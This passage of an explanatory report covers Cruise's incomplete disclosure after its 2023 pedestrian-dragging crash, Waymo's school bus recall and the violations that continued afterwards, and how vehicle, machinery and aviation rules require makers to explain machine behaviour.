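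When the DMV suspended Cruise on October 24, it cited the car's performance and, as a separate ground, Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. To decide that the car was unsafe, the department needed to know that the car had driven on with a person underneath, but it did not need to know the root cause that Exponent identified.

The delay mattered because the cars were still on the road, and the DMV could not properly weigh the risk they posed for itself until it knew about the dragging. On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Driverless service in San Francisco continued for another three weeks.

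### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and a fire department statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting these accounts. Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had expected the video to prompt questions, which they would have answered.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA and played it to city officials on the same day.

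Some evidence in Quinn Emanuel's own report suggests that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Interviewees had heard that a colleague at the DMV meeting said afterwards that they had "dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel answers that such relief does not prove Cruise had planned to deceive the DMV. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately for hours after senior staff knew this was untrue. Its head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

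The law firm's position also limits what its finding can establish. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the offence as giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The charge is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, though it was against the company, concerned its written report, and was resolved by an agreement without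 a trial.

California's rules did not require proof of intent. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that a company can break them by leaving out facts the commission needs to understand an event.

### The penalties and the end of the service

California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing but let it keep testing with a safety driver, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere. By January 2024, Vogt had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

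Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 but ended up paying $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The injured woman received $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

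General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the repaired software never built up a record in driverless passenger service. Neither did Uber's software after the Tempe crash.

### Getting the account without relying on the maker

Regulators received an incomplete account even though the car's cameras and recording systems had worked. By the morning after the crash, Cruise's staff had made or received clips of 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds, and only the longest showed the car dragging the pedestrian. When an explanation reaches a regulator only through the maker, the maker can leave out part of what happened, however good the data are.

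One remedy is to give regulators the raw data directly. If the DMV had received the 45-second file that morning, the failing connection and Cruise's silence would have mattered much less. A right to request data is weaker if the maker still chooses what to send. When the DMV asked for nine camera views of the crash, Cruise first showed it a compilation from six, leaving out the lower front cameras that showed the movement most clearly. Regulators would also have to watch the video to the end, and it could not have shown them the side-impact error. To find that error, they would need the software's internal records and staff who could interpret them.

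Fixed reporting duties are another remedy, but Cruise failed to meet the one NHTSA already had. Some of its employees said they thought the form covered only the collision. A specific question, such as whether the vehicle moved again after first stopping, would make that reading less plausible. The duty still gave NHTSA and the prosecutors a clear basis for punishing the omission.

NHTSA's settlement also imposed duties on Cruise for two years, with an option to extend them for a third. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report where and how far its cars had driven, what had changed in their software, which traffic laws they had broken, and how it was measuring safety. It also had to meet the agency quarterly and submit a plan for improving its crash reports. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it found that four others, all about low-speed crashes, also lacked necessary details about the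 driving system or the incident.

Under its settlement with the CPUC, Cruise agreed to send reports of collisions in California to both the commission and NHTSA. Its agreement with prosecutors required a safety compliance programme and annual reports on it.

These changes gave regulators more information, more often, but Cruise still wrote the reports. NHTSA's settlement did not give the agency direct access to the cars' data. The CPUC also turned down calls for an independent investigation, SFist reports, so the most detailed public account of what Cruise left out comes from a law firm that Cruise hired.

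## Waymo's school bus recall and the violations that followed the fix

Uber and Cruise changed their software after a crash, but neither then drove enough to show whether the change worked. Waymo's robotaxis stayed on the road. In December 2025 Waymo told NHTSA why its cars had been passing stopped school buses, and said it had already fixed the fault. The cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the fix.

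Waymo's cars kept driving, so its explanation can be checked against what they did next. If one software rule makes a car pass school buses, correcting that rule should end the violations. If they continue, the explanation or the repair was wrong or incomplete.

### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, on the driver's side. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median.

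On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on October 17, after the media reported the incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

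Austin's schools had better records because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD reported that the cameras had caught 19 violations since the school year began in August, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

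The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, though Reuters later put the number at six.

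### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, covers 3,067 vehicles and traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

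Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. A safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30, and the cars received it between November 5 and November 17. With the update, staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which the report does not describe.

This explanation is about as exact as the NTSB's account of the Uber crash, since it identifies a rule that engineers could change. The timing also fits, because the first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on September 22, shortly after the August release had spread through the fleet. But the report contains no data that outsiders could use to check the cause, and some evidence from before the fix doesn't fit the explanation well.

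Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone counted 19 violations that autumn, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Some of those may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. The schools have not published the individual dates, but any violation from before the release would need another explanation.

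Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs Austin's school transport, told School Transportation News that some of the cars had not stopped for the bus at all. The recall report describes cars that stop or slow down and then set off too early.

Waymo had also explained the Atlanta incident differently at first. It said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a TechCrunch story. The incident dated September 22 in the recall report may be a different one, because the report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. If the Atlanta car could not see the signals, changing its priorities would not have helped.

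### Violations after November 17

Waymo told the Austin district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. The district counted five violations after that letter and concluded prematurely that the updates weren't working. November 5 was the first day of the rollout, and the last of the 19 clips dates from November 14 at the latest, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025). The cars in those clips may still have been running the old software.

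Later violations are harder to dismiss. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports one on December 1, and Waymo says every car had the fix two weeks before that. Early that month Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. On December 19 a Waymo car drove through the oncoming lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 violations.

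The parking-lot test had little chance of finding a rare fault. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars encountered thousands of school buses a week across the country, so even several violations a week would be a small share. He also said that there had been no collisions in the Austin incidents and that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would also require knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus.

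NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, on November 6, 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after November 17, 2025. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is still open and is not a finding that the fix failed.

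NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's finding that most came after the fix doesn't match the figures that the schools had published by January. Austin recorded 19 violations before the fix was complete and five more by mid-January, so even if all nine in Atlanta came after the fix, most of the two cities' incidents came before it. NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents, perhaps including later ones or ones that Waymo itself reported.

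Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This doesn't contradict NHTSA, because most of the incidents could have happened between mid-November and March. The reply is also consistent with the latest incident with a public date, which happened on March 25. The NTSB has added that incident to its own investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

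A lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than a lack of violations would be, because a camera or police officer has to catch a violation before it is cited, and schools close for the summer. Still, Austin's cameras would probably have caught repeated violations in the spring or autumn. If Waymo's statement is right, its cars have probably improved in Austin, though the November update may not be the reason.

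### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, 2026. Its preliminary account of one Austin incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a human error that Waymo's explanation does not cover.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

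The car's log could accurately record that the car sent a question, received an answer and moved off, but not why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, looked too quickly or misunderstood the question, and the NTSB has not yet said which. Investigators would need to know what was on the agent's screen and how Waymo had trained the agent, and they would probably want to interview the agent. The NTSB had a similar problem in the Tempe case, where the driving software's log could not show what the operator was looking at.

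Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved because its software classified it as being in the bus's way. Even if Waymo had corrected that rule perfectly, the car would still have followed the agent's answer. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to improve how its agents see and judge the scene, or stop the car from setting off based on a single answer.

The question suggests that the software was uncertain whether the bus's signals were on. Waymo seems to have been looking into this too, as *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the company told FOX 7 Austin it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Recognising the lights is a different problem from the one in the recall report, where the car was already yielding to the bus and then drove on.

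The NTSB describes remote assistance in this incident only, so its role in the others is unknown. The agency has not determined a probable cause for any of them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

### Why the violations may have continued

The later violations have at least four possible explanations, each of which would leave different traces in Waymo's data.

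| Possible explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Waymo identified the wrong cause | Cars set off for some other reason, both before and after the fix |
| The violations had several causes | One type of violation disappeared after the fix and others continued |
| The repair was incomplete | Updated cars still set off to get out of a bus's way, or some cars still had the old software |
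| The cars met more school buses | Violations per encounter fell, even if the total rose |

The January 12 incident is evidence that the violations had several causes, but it is only one case. More driving near school buses cannot fully explain the violations after the fix, because if the fix had removed the only cause, there would have been none, however many buses the cars encountered.

More driving could explain why most of the incidents came after the fix. Suppose Waymo's cars committed ten violations a week during nine school weeks before the fix, and three a week during the thirty-six after it. The fix would have cut the weekly rate by 70%, yet 108 of the 198 violations would have happened afterwards. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix is therefore compatible with a large improvement, though the fix did not stop the violations entirely unless the later incidents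 turn out not to be real violations.

NHTSA had asked for much of the data needed to separate these possibilities before Waymo filed the recall. In a letter of December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. For each incident, it asked for the car's software version and, if nobody was supervising on board, when the car requested remote help. It also requested video of the scene and of any remote assistance, and a display of the car's planned path alongside the paths it predicted for others. Waymo was to briefly explain each decision that led to a possible violation and, where the video did not make the behaviour clear, show what else had influenced the decision.

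Asking for recordings as well as an explanation is better than asking for an explanation alone, because NHTSA can check Waymo's explanation against the recordings. If Waymo attributes a violation to the rule about priority vehicles, the car's recorded predictions should show the bus about to move. If the car requested remote help just before it set off, that would point to a different cause.

In its letter, however, NHTSA asks for incidents only up to December 3, about two weeks after the rollout ended, and for each vehicle's total encounters with stopped buses rather than a count by date or software version. To calculate whether violations became rarer, NHTSA would need separate counts of encounters from before the fix, after it, and after each later update. Waymo would still supply this data itself, as Uber and Cruise did in their cases.

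Even with those figures, a fall in violations would not prove that Waymo had found the right cause, because the November release changed several things at once. As with Uber's software, a more direct test would be to replay the recordings from before the fix in simulation, with only the suspect rule corrected. If some cars still drove past the bus, those violations had another cause, which the November fix might not have removed.

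## What vehicle, machinery and aviation rules ask makers to explain

After a car hurt someone or broke a traffic law in the Tempe, Cruise and Waymo cases, investigators asked why it had acted as it did. Approval usually comes before anything has gone wrong, when an authority, or in some countries the maker, has to decide whether a machine is safe enough to use. Most of the rules for that decision require evidence that the machine behaves safely, and records that someone can examine if it doesn't, but few require a reason for each thing it does.

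| Rule or guidance | Status | What makers provide | Does it ask why the machine acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, road vehicles | Likely to take effect in January 2027 | Safety case, audited safety management, tests, recorded data, reports from the road | Indirectly |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, US | Current version took effect in June 2025 | Crash reports | No, but a report can lead to an investigation that does |
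| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, UK | Passed; government planned full effect for late 2027 | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally | Investigators can ask after an incident |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, EU | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Records of safety-related software decisions | Yes, in part |
| EASA guidance and proposal, aircraft | Guidance from 2024, proposal from 2025 | Separate explanations for engineers and for pilots | Yes |
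| FAA roadmap, aircraft | Published in 2024, not binding | Nothing specific yet | No |
| IEEE 7001, any autonomous system | Voluntary | Whatever the chosen level calls for | Yes, at the higher levels |

### The United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the second regulation is a template, and each country must decide separately whether to make it law.

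Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027 and says a few manufacturers are ready to apply, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

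Under both texts, a maker must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The main document is the safety case. In it, a maker might claim that its car always waits for a stopped school bus. It might argue that the car recognises the flashing lights and that its software ranks waiting above every goal except avoiding a collision. The evidence would be simulations, track tests and road tests with buses of different makes.

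A safety case therefore explains why the maker believes the car is safe, but it need not describe how the software reached any particular decision. It can still expose a design fault that a list of test results would not. For example, an assessor who read the argument about school buses could ask what happens when a second bus is waiting behind the car. Waymo later blamed a similar conflict for its violations.

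The authority also audits the company. UN News (2026) reports that makers must run a safety management system covering the whole life of the product and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record from a database of vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The European Union already takes a similar approach in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adding makers' documentation to its performance tests because it considers the systems too complex for tests alone.

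A maker's explanation gives the assessor more to judge than a track test would, and more room for disagreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes proposed UK guidance under which makers should explain how they apply the idea of a "competent and careful" driver. One maker might compare its car with a mathematical model of an ideal driver, and another might list the behaviours such a driver would show, so two honest companies could reach different conclusions about the same car.

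The UK has also pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions match no requirement. Guidance meant to settle such questions may not arrive until after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 for its possible adoption.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the clearest demand for a reason, which the engineering society SAE proposed for that guidance. If the system is involved in a collision during the maker's own road tests, or during tests to confirm its results, the maker would have to analyse and explain the root cause. If the system helped cause the collision, the maker would also have to show, before approval, how it dealt with the causes in the final version.

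The proposal covers every step from explanation to repair, and it would apply to a crash like the one in Tempe, which happened during a company's road tests. It leaves collisions after approval to the separate reporting system, under which makers monitor their cars and report significant safety events to authorities.

### What the car has to record

The UN rules require a data recorder for automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the recorder's purpose as storing data around safety-related events so that others can analyse the events later. The Tempe investigators had no guarantee of such data and depended on what Uber had chosen to keep.

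How much a recorder's data can explain depends on what it stores. Data on speed, braking and whether the system was on show what the car did. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted proposals in February 2026 on how the recorder should handle "detected objects", and that the expert group on recorders also agreed to require an entry for visual images.

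Images and a list of objects would let an investigator compare what was in front of the car with what the software had registered. In the Cruise crash, that comparison could have shown that a person was under the car and that the software had lost track of them. It would not have shown why the software then pulled the car over. Investigators needed the recorded side impact and the rule that linked it to a milder response to explain that. A recorder common to all makers is unlikely to hold every company's internal rules.

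A common recorder is also harder to design for a car driven by a single network, which may never produce a list of objects. The UN could require such a list, but the maker might generate it with a separate program whose output the driving network never used. The record would look complete but could mislead an investigator about why the car acted as it did.

### Japan's question about single networks

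In October 2026 Japan asked the UN expert group to consider how the rules should treat end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the concerns in Japan's paper: people can see little of how such a system decides, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan also lists benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It suggests that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then change the text.

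Japan's concern about root causes applies directly to the SAE proposal. A maker with a modular system can answer a demand for root cause analysis by naming a rule, as Uber eventually could. A maker whose system is a single end-to-end network might be able to say only that the car failed in a certain kind of scene and that further training removed the failure. An authority would have to decide whether this counts as an explanation. Accepting it would reduce the requirement to showing better behaviour in a repeat test, while rejecting it could keep some end-to-end systems off the road even where they drive well.

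The group that will take up Japan's question holds its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its terms of reference require the rules to stay performance-based and technology-neutral. Requiring explanations only for end-to-end systems would be hard to reconcile with those terms. Requiring every maker to find the causes of failures would fit better, though this would be harder to do for some designs.

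Authorities may also lack the expertise to judge such explanations. According to a proposal for a UN working group on AI, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the resulting group has scheduled a reference document for June 2027.

The Netherlands would avoid much of the difficulty by checking makers' processes. Under its October 2026 proposal, makers would need a management system for AI that covers their data, model development, testing and later changes. Authorities would not need special tests for each AI product, or have to approve a model again each time its maker updated it. This would suit companies that retrain their networks often, but a well-run process does not guarantee that each release is safe. Waymo, for example, traced its school bus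 fault to a routine software release.

The European Commission has been working on measures of crash risk that need no access to the software. It tested them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Time to collision, which also takes account of speed, scored 0.832. An authority could use such measures to spot a deteriorating fleet before many people were hurt, but it would still have to ask the maker for the cause.

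### The United States and Britain

American makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so no federal official has to accept a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale. NHTSA relies heavily on what it learns afterwards. Its standing general order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Since the order's third amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had five calendar days to report the crashes NHTSA considers most serious, and they report others monthly. Before that, Cruise had to file its first report within one day.

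The order requires companies to report what happened in a crash, but not why their software made a decision. NHTSA calls these crashes a primary source of information about possible defects. The agency can use its investigative powers to ask for reasons, as it did when it told Waymo to explain each decision that led to a possible school bus violation. American regulators therefore ask for an explanation when there is already a sign of a problem. A fault that has not yet caused a crash, such as stopping for a picture of a cyclist, may never be reported.

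NHTSA may ask for more in future. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it asked the public whether the UN's global template would work alongside American standards, and the United States later voted for the template. Countries that vote for such a template are expected to start considering whether to adopt it into their own law, but they may decide against it. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and data recording. Public comment stays open until July 31, 2027.

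Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives and satisfy the authorities that it can do so. The test is how the car drives, and the act does not require the software to give reasons for its decisions.

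Two other parts of the act bear more directly on explanations. One makes it a crime to give false information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information, and is aimed at the kind of omission Cruise made. The other provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. They can look for the cause of a failure even when nobody is suspected of breaking the law.

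The government planned to bring the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring self-driving vehicles to British roads in the meantime by offering one approach to safety, approval and data recording.

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published on July 30, 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China told the UN in January that its national rules would follow the draft global text but add more detailed provisions.

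### Robots and other machinery in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers factory robots, mobile warehouse robots and many other machines. It replaces a 2006 directive written before machines commonly used software that learns. It applies from January 20, 2027, a date that a correction in 2023 changed from January 14. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, mainly to let makers supply their documents digitally.

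The regulation requires certain machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, such as a program that stops a robot arm when a camera detects a person nearby. The data must be kept for one year after collection. A national authority can obtain the data only to check that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, and it must give reasons for its request. A separate log of safety software versions and of interventions in the machine must remain available for five years.

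Under this duty, an authority investigating why a robot arm struck a worker could find out whether the software detected the person and decided not to stop. But the duty leaves out many of the robot's decisions. If the arm drops a heavy box on someone's foot because the network that plans its grip wrongly estimated the weight, the record may not include the grip decision unless grip planning is a safety function. The provision also does not give injured workers, unions or insurers a right to request the data, though they may be able to get it in court.

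Under another provision, a machine whose behaviour can develop by itself should, where relevant, tell the operators working beside it what it plans to do. The regulation gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example. Few other binding texts mention a machine's reasons. The provision appears among the rules on ergonomics, which aim to reduce discomfort and strain. A short message such as "moving left to fetch a part" could satisfy a worker, but the regulation sets no test for whether that message describes what actually produced the movement.

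### What a pilot needs and what an investigator needs

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who the explanation is for. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

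Suppose a cockpit system advises a pilot to divert to another airport. The pilot has perhaps a minute to decide, and needs to know that a storm is closing the planned runway and how certain the advice is. If the advice turns out to be wrong, an engineer trying to fix the system needs more detail than the pilot would have time to use, including the weather data the system received, the version of the model, how well its training data covered such storms, and what it displayed to the crew.

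EASA therefore sets different objectives for the two groups. For engineers and investigators, the applicant identifies who needs explanations, documents the methods that provide them, and makes sure the system records enough data to explain its behaviour after a flight. For a pilot, the explanation must be clear, relevant to the decision, suitably detailed and available in time. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more independent systems for later.

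In November 2025 EASA published for public comment a proposal to turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Such specifications usually let a company show by other means that it has met the same aim, but they would give certifiers an agreed list of explanations to look for, which the UN has not given car approval authorities.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been more cautious. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets principles for bringing AI into aviation gradually and under existing safety requirements where possible. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because a certifier's test results hold only until the system changes. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design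 and use it. The roadmap has no counterpart to EASA's detailed objectives for pilots and engineers.

### A standard and a recorder that makers can choose to use

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lets a maker or customer state how transparent an autonomous system should be. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for each of several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. A company could therefore choose a high level for investigators and a low one for bystanders.

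For users, the lower levels involve manuals and training. A higher level lets the user ask the machine why it just did something, and the next adds questions about what it would do in a given situation. The levels for certifiers concern how much they can learn about the system's design and the maker's checks. For investigators, the levels depend mainly on what the machine records before an accident. A machine at a high level could still give false reasons unless somebody tests its explanations against its behaviour.

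Alan Winfield, a roboticist who led the work on the standard, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, had earlier argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store time-stamped sensor readings, movements and internal decisions, and where possible the reasons for those decisions. These records would give investigators much of what they need. The name can be confusing because a "black-box system" is an opaque one, while this recorder is meant to make machines less opaque.

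Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later drafted an open specification for such a recorder in social robots, which talk to people or help them at home. In the RoboTIPS project, they also staged robot accidents. Volunteers played the people involved, and investigators used interviews and recorded data to work out what had happened. These exercises can show that a log lacks an important entry or that investigators can't read it. They are weaker evidence about real accidents, where a company may dispute the findings or hold back data, as Cruise did.

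### Why the demands differ

Part of the difference comes from who can use an explanation while the machine is running. A pilot can reject a system's advice and a worker can step out of a robot's way, so both can act on an explanation if it comes in time. A passenger in a driverless taxi usually has no controls except a button to request a stop, so road rules focus on explanations for the authority and the investigator.

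Regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate that no test programme could confirm directly. Aviation certifiers have therefore long examined how engineers designed a system, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This tracing fails for a trained network, because no single line of code corresponds to a requirement, and EASA's explainability objectives help to make up for that. Cars crash far more often than airliners, and a large fleet can produce useful injury statistics within a few years, so road authorities have more to gain from monitoring how vehicles behave.

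The rules also reflect when each authority gets involved. European authorities approve a vehicle before it is sold, so they need a reasoned case from the maker by then. NHTSA mostly acts after sale and uses crash reports to decide what to investigate.

### Whether explanations change approval decisions

Some advisers to governments want approval to depend more on explanations. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an organisation with 69 member countries, recommends designing AI systems so that they explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions. The forum says this ensures that known risks do not return, which overstates what explanations can do. An explanation can direct engineers to a fault, but only the system's later behaviour can show whether they have fixed it. Waymo gave NHTSA a specific cause for its school bus violations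 and changed the software, but its cars passed more stopped buses afterwards.

The forum's other recommendations would provide that check. It wants authorities to keep changing and randomising their test scenarios so that makers cannot design a car to pass a known list. It also wants them to collect incident reports along with the distances driven. The forum warns that people with the skills to assess AI are concentrated in private companies. An authority without such staff could receive an accurate explanation and still be unable to judge it.

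Balcombe (2023) made more modest claims about what explanations could contribute in an earlier presentation to a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*. The presentation listed explainability beside predictability as a basis for authorising vehicles, but the evidence it named was testing and simulation before authorisation and driving records afterwards.

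Outsiders can seldom tell whether an explanation changed an authority's decision, because makers' approval files are usually confidential. No authority can yet have approved a car under Regulation No. 185, because it has not yet entered into force. Even a published approval would reveal little if it said only that the safety case was satisfactory, since the authority might have reached the same decision from the test results alone.

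Authorities could test whether explanations help by having assessors record a provisional verdict on the test results, read the maker's explanation, and then record a second verdict. A changed verdict would show that the explanation had influenced the assessors. To learn whether it had improved their judgment, authorities would have to compare both verdicts with how the vehicle later performed. They could start with SAE's proposed duty to explain test collisions, because each case would include the maker's stated cause and a repair that authorities could test before approval.

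## Heat maps, edited images and question answering as checks on driving networks

Engineers can find out what a trained driving network responded to by making heat maps or edited images, or by questioning a model that handles both pictures and text. For example, a network that computes steering commands from pictures taken by a camera behind the windscreen might steer left on a straight road where a parked van juts into the lane.

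A heat map of that picture might highlight the lane line and the rear of the van. An edited image would show the smallest realistic change that alters the command. A program might find that change by sliding the van gradually towards the kerb until the network steers straight on. With question answering, a person types "Why is the car moving left?" and the model outputs "To pass the parked van".

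The program that produces an edited image also checks it by running the driving network on it and confirming that the command has changed. Heat maps and written answers need a separate test, and a written answer may come from a model that has no influence on the steering.

### NVIDIA's heat maps

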